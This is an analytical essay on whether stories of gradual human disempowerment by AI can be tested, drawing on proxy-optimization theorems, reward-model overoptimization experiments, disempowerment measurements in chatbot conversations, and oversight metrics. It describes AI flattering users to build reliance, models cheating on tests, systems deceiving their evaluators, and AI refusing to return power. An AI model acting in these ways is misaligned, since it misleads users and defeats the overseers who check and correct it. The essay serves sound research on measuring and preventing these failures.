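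A trial like this could test one step of the gradual disempowerment thesis, that offices needing fewer staff serve people worse. But researchers can't compare a whole country with a second copy in which the government still depends on its citizens, so they have to compare the present with the past. The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution did this for jobs, according to Money's *Don't Blame AI for the Crummy Job Market — Yet* (2025). They measured how much the mix of occupations in the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. They then compared this with the years after the arrival of computers in 1984 and the internet in 1996, and with a period from 2016 that had no comparable breakthrough. The changes after ChatGPT didn't look much different from those in the earlier periods.

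That makes a sudden upheaval in the job market through mid-2025 unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a slow one, because the mix of occupations is always changing, and a small effect that built up each year could stay within the normal range of change for a long time.

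## What do mathematical models of proxy optimization show?

A mathematical model can show what would have to be true for AI to cause a slow decline, though statistics can't yet settle whether it is causing one. Suppose a school divides a budget of 10 between exam preparation (x) and everything else it does, such as music, play and pastoral care (y). Inspectors measure only x, but the pupils' welfare is ln x + ln y. The logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its input grows and falls steeply as its input nears zero, so pupils gain little from extra money for something already well funded and suffer badly when something gets almost nothing.

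| Budget | Exam preparation (x) | Everything else (y) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

With a budget of 10, the school does best by splitting the money evenly between exam preparation and everything else, which gives a welfare of 3.22. As the head moves money towards exam preparation, which inspectors measure, the proxy nearly doubles while welfare falls to about zero. But if the budget grows to 100 and the head spends 90 on exam preparation, welfare is 6.80. The proxy is as lopsided as before, but everything else now gets 10 instead of 5.

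The harm therefore depends on whether the unmeasured goods lose resources, and how much they lose. With this formula, pupils are better off than at the start whenever x times y is more than 25. A head with a budget of 100 could cut everything else from 5 to 1 and still leave pupils better off, but not if she cut it to 0.1. This may partly explain Garfinkel's observation that life improved after the Industrial Revolution even though people pursued proxies harder. The economy grew so much that many unmeasured goods gained too.

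Influence is different because people's share of the decisions that shape society can't exceed 100%, however rich they become. The formula also assumes that enough of one good can make up for almost any shortage of the other. People who value self-government for its own sake would dispute that assumption, and calculation can't settle the disagreement.

### When does a proxy end in disaster?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a much more general version of this problem. In their model, a robot changes a world with many features, all of which people value. Resources are limited, and people give the robot a goal that covers only some of the features. They proved that if the robot reaches the best state for its goal and settles there, every feature missing from the goal is at its lowest possible value. If a missing feature were any higher, the robot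 could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal, so the state wouldn't be the best one for that goal.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so their main theorem needs two further conditions. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, a condition called compactness. Second, at least one neglected feature must be able to fall very low. If both hold, optimising any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, whatever method the robot uses.

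They illustrate this with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the ranking system maximises only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero, it ends with about 7 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14. In the simulation, welfare rose at first, levelled off and then fell. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever pair of features the designers chose to reward.

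One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any feature that its goal leaves out, so that every gain on the proxy is a real gain. In the school, the head would have to keep spending 5 on everything else, and could spend more on exam preparation only when the budget grew. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot protect many features that nobody has listed.

People could also keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals they would look at the world and either switch the robot off or give it a new goal, based on the features that matter most to them at that point. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, since a wasteful robot could destroy much of something unmeasured for a tiny gain on the proxy. People must also still be able to change the robot's goal, and the robot must not change the world faster than they can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell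 proved that, under their assumptions, people who combine the two remedies will reach the best possible state.

In his measured-goals story, Christiano effectively predicts that these conditions will fail. People in the story improve the proxies for a while, until the repairs become too hard for them. So his defenders and critics agree that bad proxies do harm if nobody corrects them, but disagree about whether people will be able to keep correcting them.

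### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth agrees that maximising a proxy often ends badly but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. One problem is that it is too weak to guarantee harm. He imagines a world with two equally valuable features, happiness and beauty, and a robot that maximises only happiness. The robot ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is a gain if the world starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4, but a loss if it starts with 3 of each, for a total of 6. Compactness holds in both cases. The theorem guarantees harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it can't fall below zero.

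Neth is right that compactness is also too strong a condition. It fails in any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can still do harm in such a world. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were asking when the harm has no limit, a question that requires a stronger condition. Neth's objection matters more for the measured-goals story, which can be true even if the harm is limited.

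Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some neglected feature is above its minimum today and that any achievable world where it sank to the minimum would be worse than today's. If this condition holds, fully optimising the proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers could make up for their having no significance at all.

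Growth can make this condition fail too. Suppose the law guarantees at least 1 for everything else the school does. With a budget of 10, a head who cuts everything else to that minimum leaves 9 for exam preparation. Since 9 times 1 is less than 25, pupils are worse off than at the start, and Actual Balance holds. With a budget of 100, she has 99 for exam preparation, so pupils are better off and the condition fails. Pupils break even at a budget of 26. Neth keeps the available resources fixed, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do, which is a serious omission if AI makes the economy grow quickly. A critic of the slow-failure stories could accept all of this mathematics and still expect growth to more than make up for the damage.

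Neth also doubts the remedies, because choosing the features that matter most requires measuring all of them, and people use proxies when they can't do that. He is right that this rules out perfect correction. But people can often measure occasionally what they can't measure all the time. An inspector who spends a week in a school every five years can form a view of its music and pastoral care, even though weekly inspections would cost too much.

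He thinks a more modest strategy is plausible, in which people optimise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. They don't have to measure everything, but they have to know that things are getting worse and that the proxy is the cause, rather than, say, a natural disaster. Surveys of moral decline and the dispute over young people's jobs suggest that both are hard. His results, like those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, apply only in the long run, so they can't be used to predict when a proxy will start to do harm.

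### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy and a goal can diverge when people optimise the proxy.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes random error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky ones | The candidate with the best test result was probably lucky as well as able |
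| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal breaks down at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy, or on whatever links it to the goal, breaks the link | A teacher raises marks by altering them, and nobody learns more |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the proxy | British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

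Regressional error affects every imperfect proxy, but in simple cases it only makes the gains smaller than they look. If luck varies as much as ability among job candidates, and both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average in ability. An employer who picks higher scorers still gets more able staff, though less able than their scores suggest. So a proxy's drift from its goal is weak evidence for slow failure. A story in which life gets worse needs at least one of the other three kinds of error.

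A police force that suppresses complaints is a causal failure from its chief's point of view and an adversarial one from the public's. The influence-seeking story is adversarial throughout, since the system behaves well to get past the people judging it. Most experiments on proxies provide little evidence about adversarial failure, because the systems in them couldn't plan this kind of deception.

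### What happened to the reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran an experiment that much later work builds on. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and repeatedly checking it against real people is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained other, mostly much smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised a chatbot against one of these models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

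"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports experiments with reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, in which a chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With both methods, the gold score, which stands in for true quality, rose and then fell while the proxy score from the reward model kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2 and return to its starting level at d = 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, d(α − β log d).

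Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it with up to 60,000. This is the kind of risky prediction that Popper wanted, and it is rare in this field.

Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger chatbot didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. This counts slightly against the idea that more capable AI always exploits its proxy more, though the team compared only two sizes. The team thought the decline was mostly extremal, because the reward models were judging answers unlike those they had been trained on. They warned that the pattern might break down once AI can manipulate its reward model.

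A more important limit for Christiano's story is that the gold model was correct by definition, so the team couldn't study cases where the judges are mistaken. They gave the example of a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learnt only to look as if it was grasping a ball. In the measured-goals story, much of the damage comes from people approving results that look good to them.

Since 2022, researchers have found the same pattern in newer training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The formula that fitted reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. So developers can't avoid the problem simply by leaving out the explicit proxy.

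Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance that developers let the chatbot move, whichever is smaller. They tested the formula's dependence on the number of comparisons, using up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a large reward model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

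Because logarithms grow slowly, developers who increase their comparisons from a thousand to a million raise the achievable gain by only about 41% under this formula, provided they also let the chatbot move further. To support twice as much movement, they need to square the number of comparisons, so feedback has to grow far faster than optimisation. If something similar held outside the laboratory, people's checking could fall behind even if they did more of it every year. But that is a big extrapolation from reward models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

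### Mild and catastrophic failures

The harm from over-optimising a proxy depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can be. Adult heights have light tails, meaning that extreme values are so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as average. Wealth has heavy tails, and some people are a million times richer than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how this difference affects a chatbot that developers penalise for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors have light tails, developers can relax the penalty and real quality can rise without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, some chatbots will get enormous scores while being no more useful than the original.

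Kwa and colleagues call this second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The term means that all the benefit of training disappears, and doesn't imply that anyone comes to harm. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring but doesn't guarantee steady improvement, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in practice. Kwa and colleagues also point out that heavy tails are common in the real world. Their result for reward models might not apply if companies trained AI on sales or votes instead.

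Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use "catastrophe" in the stronger sense in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix the objective. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex world will tend to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the AI's competence. They also show that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

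This result supports part of the slow-failure stories, since a proxy that worked well for years could become dangerous as AI improved, even if nobody changed the proxy. Past success would then be weak evidence of safety. But the proof covers a fixed goal, and critics mainly argue that people will change it. The proof doesn't show that a company would fail to respond if it noticed the harm.

### A simulation of shortsighted government

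Some researchers have tried to model the loss of human control in society itself. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that focus on visible crises, neglect prevention and hand more and more decisions to AI. Officials gradually lose the ability to question the AI's recommendations, so they hand over even more.

In the model, an institution's capacity to question AI shrinks every year by 8% multiplied by the share of decisions it has delegated, and by a further 9% if officials aren't using their skills. An agency that delegated everything and never practised would lose 17% a year and have about 6% of its capacity left after 15 years. In the main simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, compared with 40 to 50 years if the losses are slower and 8 to 12 if they are faster. Sahoo concludes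 that the model's parameters affect when institutions reach this point but not whether they do.

That conclusion follows from the form of the equation, which multiplies each year's capacity by a number no greater than one, so capacity can stay the same or fall but can't recover. Changing the loss rate from 8% to 3% or 15% doesn't test this assumption. If training restored 5% of capacity a year, an agency that delegated half of its decisions, and whose officials stayed in practice, would lose 4% and regain 5%, so it would slowly improve. A critic who believes that institutions can learn therefore has no reason to accept the simulation's result.

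The 8% figure has little support. Sahoo presents it as a cautious figure based on research into outsourcing, privatisation and people's reliance on AI. The only source credited with a figure of about 8% a year is a 1989 book by John Donahue, which supposedly followed Britain's prison service as contractors took over. But Britain's first privately run prison didn't open until 1992. The paper cites "Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity" for the claim that institutions lose 10% to 15% of their capability when someone changes role. It cites "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory" for the claim that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month, which supports the separate 9% figure.

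The paper also treats a monthly loss of 10% to 15% in people's ability to correct AI as support for an annual loss of the same size. But someone who loses 10% of a skill every month loses 72% of it in a year. Other figures are losses per task or per change of role, which we can convert to annual rates only if we know how often those things happen. The 8% is best read as a guess.

Sahoo also checks the idea against US federal budgets. Inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which the paper describes as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, so $150 billion was roughly 5% of the total. Even if prevention spending did fall, that would be weak evidence about AI, since almost all of the fall would have happened before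 governments had any AI capable of taking over their decisions.

Despite these flaws, the paper makes clear that a better model would need measurements of how quickly officials lose the ability to question AI and how quickly they can regain it.

### An adviser that can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one person and one AI adviser. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't find the way alone. Her goals haven't changed, but she has got out of the habit of overruling it. This casts doubt on the common assumption that an AI that can only give advice is safe because the user can ignore it.

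In the model, the user's reliance on the AI is the share of her behaviour that follows its advice. In each round, the AI can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes her rely on it more, for example by flattering her. Its reward is her approval, which increases with her reliance. Flattery therefore lowers the AI's reward in the current round but raises it in every later round.

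In his example, a flattering message loses the AI 0.1 units of approval and makes a user who starts with no reliance 1 percentage point more reliant. That adds 0.01 units of approval to each later round, but the AI gives each round only 95% as much weight as the one before. The later approval is worth about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, slightly too little to make up for the loss, and about 0.102 in a session of 16, which is enough. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the AI does best by building up reliance until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. If it gives each round 99% as much weight as the last, that share rises to about 90%.

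| Reliance gained from the first flattering message | Shortest session in which flattery pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | None |
| 1 percentage point | 16 rounds |
| 2 percentage points | 7 rounds |

The other rows of the table come from changing one of Oberman's assumptions and keeping the rest. If each message builds half as much reliance, the AI never has a reason to flatter. If each builds twice as much, seven rounds are enough to give it one. The threshold depends on these numbers, which Oberman chose for illustration, so the jump between 15 and 16 rounds shows how the incentive works but isn't a forecast for any real chatbot.

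His results about safeguards depend less on particular numbers. A safety check at launch can't limit the eventual loss, because it measures only the AI's initial influence, which the AI's own messages then increase. A firm cap on influence limits how much control the user can lose, and wiping the AI's memory often enough removes its reason to build reliance. Neither undoes the effects of advice the user has already followed. The cap's guarantee is also weak, since with the 95% weighting it is uninformative unless the cap is below 5%.

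Oberman's model leaves out some important things, as he acknowledges. A driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, which neither follows nor ignores the advice. The model also doesn't cover skills that fade from lack of use, or an AI that changes what the user wants. And it describes a single relationship, whereas in a society the people who set and enforce the cap would be relying on AI advisers too, so the cap might not stay fixed.

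### What the models add to testability

A mathematical model makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole story. For example, they can object that Sahoo's model lacks a recovery term, or question Oberman's assumption about how much reliance a flattering message creates. But a model can produce almost any date if nobody has measured its parameters. Sahoo's range is 8 to 50 years, which is wide enough to fit most people's expectations.

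Gao and colleagues could test their formula because they had a gold model to compare the proxy with, but nobody has an equivalent for a society. Researchers can still measure some of the missing numbers. For example, an agency that had handed all its decisions to AI could ask a random sample of officials each year to judge cases without it, and compare their accuracy with what it was before the change. If delegation removed 8% of their ability a year, they would keep 92% after one year and 66% after five. At 3% a year, they would keep 97% and 86%. One year probably wouldn't be enough to tell these rates apart, but five years should be. If the officials' accuracy hardly changed, or recovered after some training, the simulation's central assumption would be wrong.

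Oberman's model also makes a prediction that developers could test by training copies of the same chatbot on users' approval, giving some a memory that lasts for months and wiping the others' memory after every short session. If he is right, the copies with long memories should do more to make users depend on them. If the copies behaved alike even over very long relationships, either flattery builds less reliance than he supposes or this kind of training doesn't make chatbots plan that far ahead.

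## Can the loss of human influence be measured?

Testing officials without their software would measure one skill in one agency, but slow-failure stories are about people's influence over a whole society. To track that influence, researchers have to define it, measure it now, and say in advance which results would be good news. Measuring it now keeps them from later treating an already reduced level of influence as normal. Naming the good results in advance keeps people from interpreting every result as support for their forecasts.

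### What counts as influence?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the debate about losing control to AI as "both diverse and divided". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale for human agency. A score of 0 means people have no meaningful agency, and 1 means they can effectively shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how society governs AI. A low score amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic way to recover, so researchers have to measure both how much influence people have and whether they could regain it. The scale doesn't account for how influence is distributed, so a society where a tenth of people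 make all the decisions might score well.

Oberman's model of the AI adviser compares how well a user does, judged by her original goals, with what she could have achieved at the start without the AI. In real life, nobody knows that baseline unless someone tested her at the start. Kulveit and colleagues have the same problem on a larger scale, and admit that they lack an external reference point for how well many institutions serve people.

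### What people hand over to a chatbot

Chatbot companies can see what individual users ask for, so data about individuals are easier to get. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

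Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Reality distortion occurs when a chatbot leads her to believe the forest is only scrubland. Value judgement distortion occurs when it pressures her into putting economic needs first, though she cares more about wildlife. Action distortion occurs when she asks it to write her public comment and the comment doesn't say what she thinks.

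Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment by itself. In their example, people who can't navigate by the stars aren't disempowered if they have GPS. By that standard, Oberman's driver isn't disempowered as long as the directions take her where she wants to go. It is a reasonable way to judge her situation today, but it doesn't account for whether she could manage if the directions became unreliable.

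The team usually couldn't see users' values or what users did after the conversation, so it mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Conversations with severe reality distortion potential included ones where Claude told users that strangers really were conspiring against them.

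Opus 4.5 gave that grade to 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though still above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

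The team also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, actual reality distortion in 0.048%, and no actual value judgement distortion. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

Rare events are also hard to count accurately. Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but if it wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say readers shouldn't treat their figures as precise estimates.

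### A rise that nobody can explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the team couldn't measure earlier years in the same way. Instead, they graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

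Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before that increase, but the rate rose over several months, and the team couldn't establish why. Although people talked to Claude more about risky subjects, the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects can't fully explain the increase.

The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have distortion potential and another 300 contain simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the users in those 300 conversations no longer leave ratings, the share with distortion potential rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number of such conversations is still 50.

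Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, probably because many regretted it. But ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, which suggests they hadn't noticed. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of influence. The high ratings also fit Oberman's assumption that users approve of an adviser who makes them more reliant.

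Training doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distorting answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model to pick the best ones. Picking more selectively barely changed how often the chosen answer was distorting. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, but the rate should have risen if reward models strongly favoured such answers.

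### From users to institutions

The study covers one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately. It also covers individuals, while Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with institutions. A man who lets Claude write all his love letters may still have an employer who needs him and a government that listens to him. A country could also hand its courts to software without a chatbot misleading anyone. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the distortions they measure.

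The conversations do suggest a link. People working with AI will probably compete with people working alone before AI systems compete with people directly. If the teams with AI win because they are faster, but their work doesn't reflect their members' values, important work will drift away from what people want. The conversations can't test this because they don't show which teams won.

Sharma, who wrote most of the paper, and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in Claude appearing harmless. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, so they have a stake in the danger appearing real. Outsiders can't check the conversations, but the team published its grading instructions, so other companies could repeat the study. The study meets the three requirements better than most proposals do because it has a definition,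 a starting value from December 2025, and a clear direction, since a lower rate on the same test would be good news.

### Counting the groups that can decide

Influence over an institution depends partly on who can settle its decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026, published with the American policy research organisation RAND) models this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a coalition is usually called decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power.

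Suppose a committee of five people allocates council housing by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The council then starts replacing members with AI systems, one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of three people | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
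| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the remaining three people can still decide if they all agree. With three AI members, people can't decide anything without an AI vote, and the AI systems can decide everything without people. The third replacement looks much like the second but has a far greater effect. If decisions needed four votes instead, people would lose the power to decide alone at the second replacement, but AI systems wouldn't gain it until the fourth.

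Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. The housing committee always has ten minimal coalitions of three, and only their membership changes.

They also describe three ways people lose influence. The table shows AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. If two members retired and the council didn't replace them, any two of the remaining three could decide, so the minimal coalition would shrink from three people to two. In AI agenda control, the AI has no vote but shapes which options people see. If software picked 20 of 300 housing applicants for the committee to consider, five people would still cast all the votes.

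The simple count in the table can't detect agenda control. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called agenda control practically invisible because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. Researchers would also have to look at the 280 rejected applicants. They could give human reviewers a random sample and see how many the reviewers would have shortlisted.

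### When the rules mislead

Another limit predates AI. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, cautioned that an analysis of the power that rules give people isn't enough to predict how they will behave. In the housing committee, two AI members that run on the same model might always vote together. The three people can still outvote them, but only if all three oppose them. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the AI pair gets its way 87.5% of the time. Each person gets the result she voted for 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% when all five members were people voting independently.

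Counting seats can also exaggerate the loss. An AI member that always votes as the housing minister instructs gives the minister a second vote, so a person still holds that influence.

In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A country would reach this state if either one AI system or a human dictator settled its housing, taxes and defence. The end state therefore fits both Davidson's fear of concentrated power and Kulveit and colleagues' fear that everyone will lose power, and the two cases differ only in who belongs to the coalition.

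Any organisation with written voting rules could count its coalitions now to record a baseline. Boudreaux said in June 2026 that RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. But Goodhart's law applies to measures of human influence too. If regulators required one person in every such coalition, an agency could comply by hiring someone who signs whatever the software recommends.

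### How often do people overrule the software?

In the interview, Boudreaux suggests more practical warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI handles one task or many. He gives no figures for any of these. Organisations could easily record overrides, but a falling override rate can be a good or a bad sign.

Suppose software advises a bank on 1,000 loans a month, and staff overrule it only when they spot a mistake.

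| | Mistakes by the software | Mistakes staff correct | Override rate | Share of mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 40 | 4% | 80% |
| The software improves | 10 | 8 | 0.8% | 80% |
| Staff stop checking carefully | 50 | 8 | 0.8% | 16% |

The override rate is the same in the last two rows, though in one the staff are still checking and in the other they have almost stopped. The bank could tell them apart by planting deliberate mistakes and counting how many its staff catch. Some airports test their screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. A rise in the share of planted mistakes that people catch is clearly good news.

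Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Few of their proposals come with a starting value.

| Indicator | Starting value they give | What would be good news |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of GDP | About 60% in the US, stable for over a century | It holds steady as AI spreads |
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | None | It stays small, or grows without reducing people's control |
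| Share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes | None | It stays low |
| Share of popular content that people mostly make | None | It stays high |
| Complexity of laws | None | Laws become easier for people to follow |

Workers' share of GDP is the best-documented indicator but one of the least direct. It measures income, and people could stay well paid while approving whatever software suggested. The share could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. AI's share of GDP is harder to measure, because national accounts usually count the income an AI system generates as income of the company that uses it.

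Researchers can work out some of the missing starting values later. Governments keep old laws, so someone in 2036 could measure how complex the laws of 2026 were. Companies are less likely to record whether a manager or software really made a decision, so researchers may be unable to reconstruct this later unless companies start recording it now.

### Could people take the decisions back?

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Yearly checks of officials' accuracy without AI would cover part of this, but accurate officials might still be too few or too slow to replace the software. A benefits agency could also switch its software off for a week each year and record how many claims its staff process. A rise in that number would be good news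 even if the software was making more of the everyday decisions.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state would be hard to reverse. AI systems in control might refuse to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many organisations would be costly and complicated. The yearly tests would measure the loss of skills and some of the cost. They would provide little evidence of whether AI systems would refuse to return power, because an agency can run them only while its managers can still switch the software off.

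## Have events since 2019 borne the stories out?

Christiano published his two stories in March 2019, so readers can now compare them with more than seven years of events. In *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence of the measured-goals story at the end of the 2010s, even though companies were already using a lot of machine learning and a gradual failure ought to show up well before AI matches people's general abilities.

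Shah replied that AI still had a very minor effect on the economy, but that worries about fairness were already evidence for the story. He argued that nobody can measure the fairness of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups. Suppose a bank uses one that perfectly predicts which applicants will repay a loan. If 80 of 100 applicants in one neighbourhood would repay, and 50 of 100 in another, the bank lends to 80 people in the first and 50 in the second. This is fair in that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it seems unfair that the second neighbourhood gets far fewer loans. The bank can measure repayments exactly, but to measure fairness it first has to choose a definition.

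That is a gap between what people can measure and what they care about. But it is weak evidence for the story, because human loan officers faced the same choice and Shah's evidence was that people were complaining, as critics expect.

Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the same decade differently from Grue_Slinky. In a comment on *What failure looks like*, he asked whether Christiano was describing a future catastrophe or just current events. He thought machine learning was already making the measured-goals problems much worse, though they had been bad before it. He didn't think machine learning was causing the influence-seeking problems yet.

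The table lists the main events since 2019 and the prediction each side would probably have made. Few people wrote such predictions down beforehand, so hindsight makes both sides look more accurate than they would have been.

| What happened | What a believer would have predicted | What a critic would have predicted |
|---|---|---|
| An update trained partly on users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew it within days (2025) | Good ratings would outweigh testers' doubts | The company would notice and undo the change |
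| A model cheated so often in tests that nobody could say how capable it was (2026) | Systems would learn to beat the test | Testers would catch them, and developers would reduce the cheating |
| Programmers with AI wrote far more code but released only a little more software (2026) | Output that is easy to count would grow much faster than useful output | Useless output would do little harm, because people would ignore it |
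| Chatbots came to understand what people mean | Understanding wouldn't stop systems from pursuing the score | Better understanding would bring better behaviour |
| About 24% of US firms used AI (autumn 2026) | Competition would push the share up year after year | Use would spread slowly and stay shallow |
| The best-known failures were sudden and public | Other failures would build up quietly | People would see failures and respond |

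In several rows both predictions came true. Believers mostly predict how trouble starts, while critics predict what people do about it.

### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture of reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

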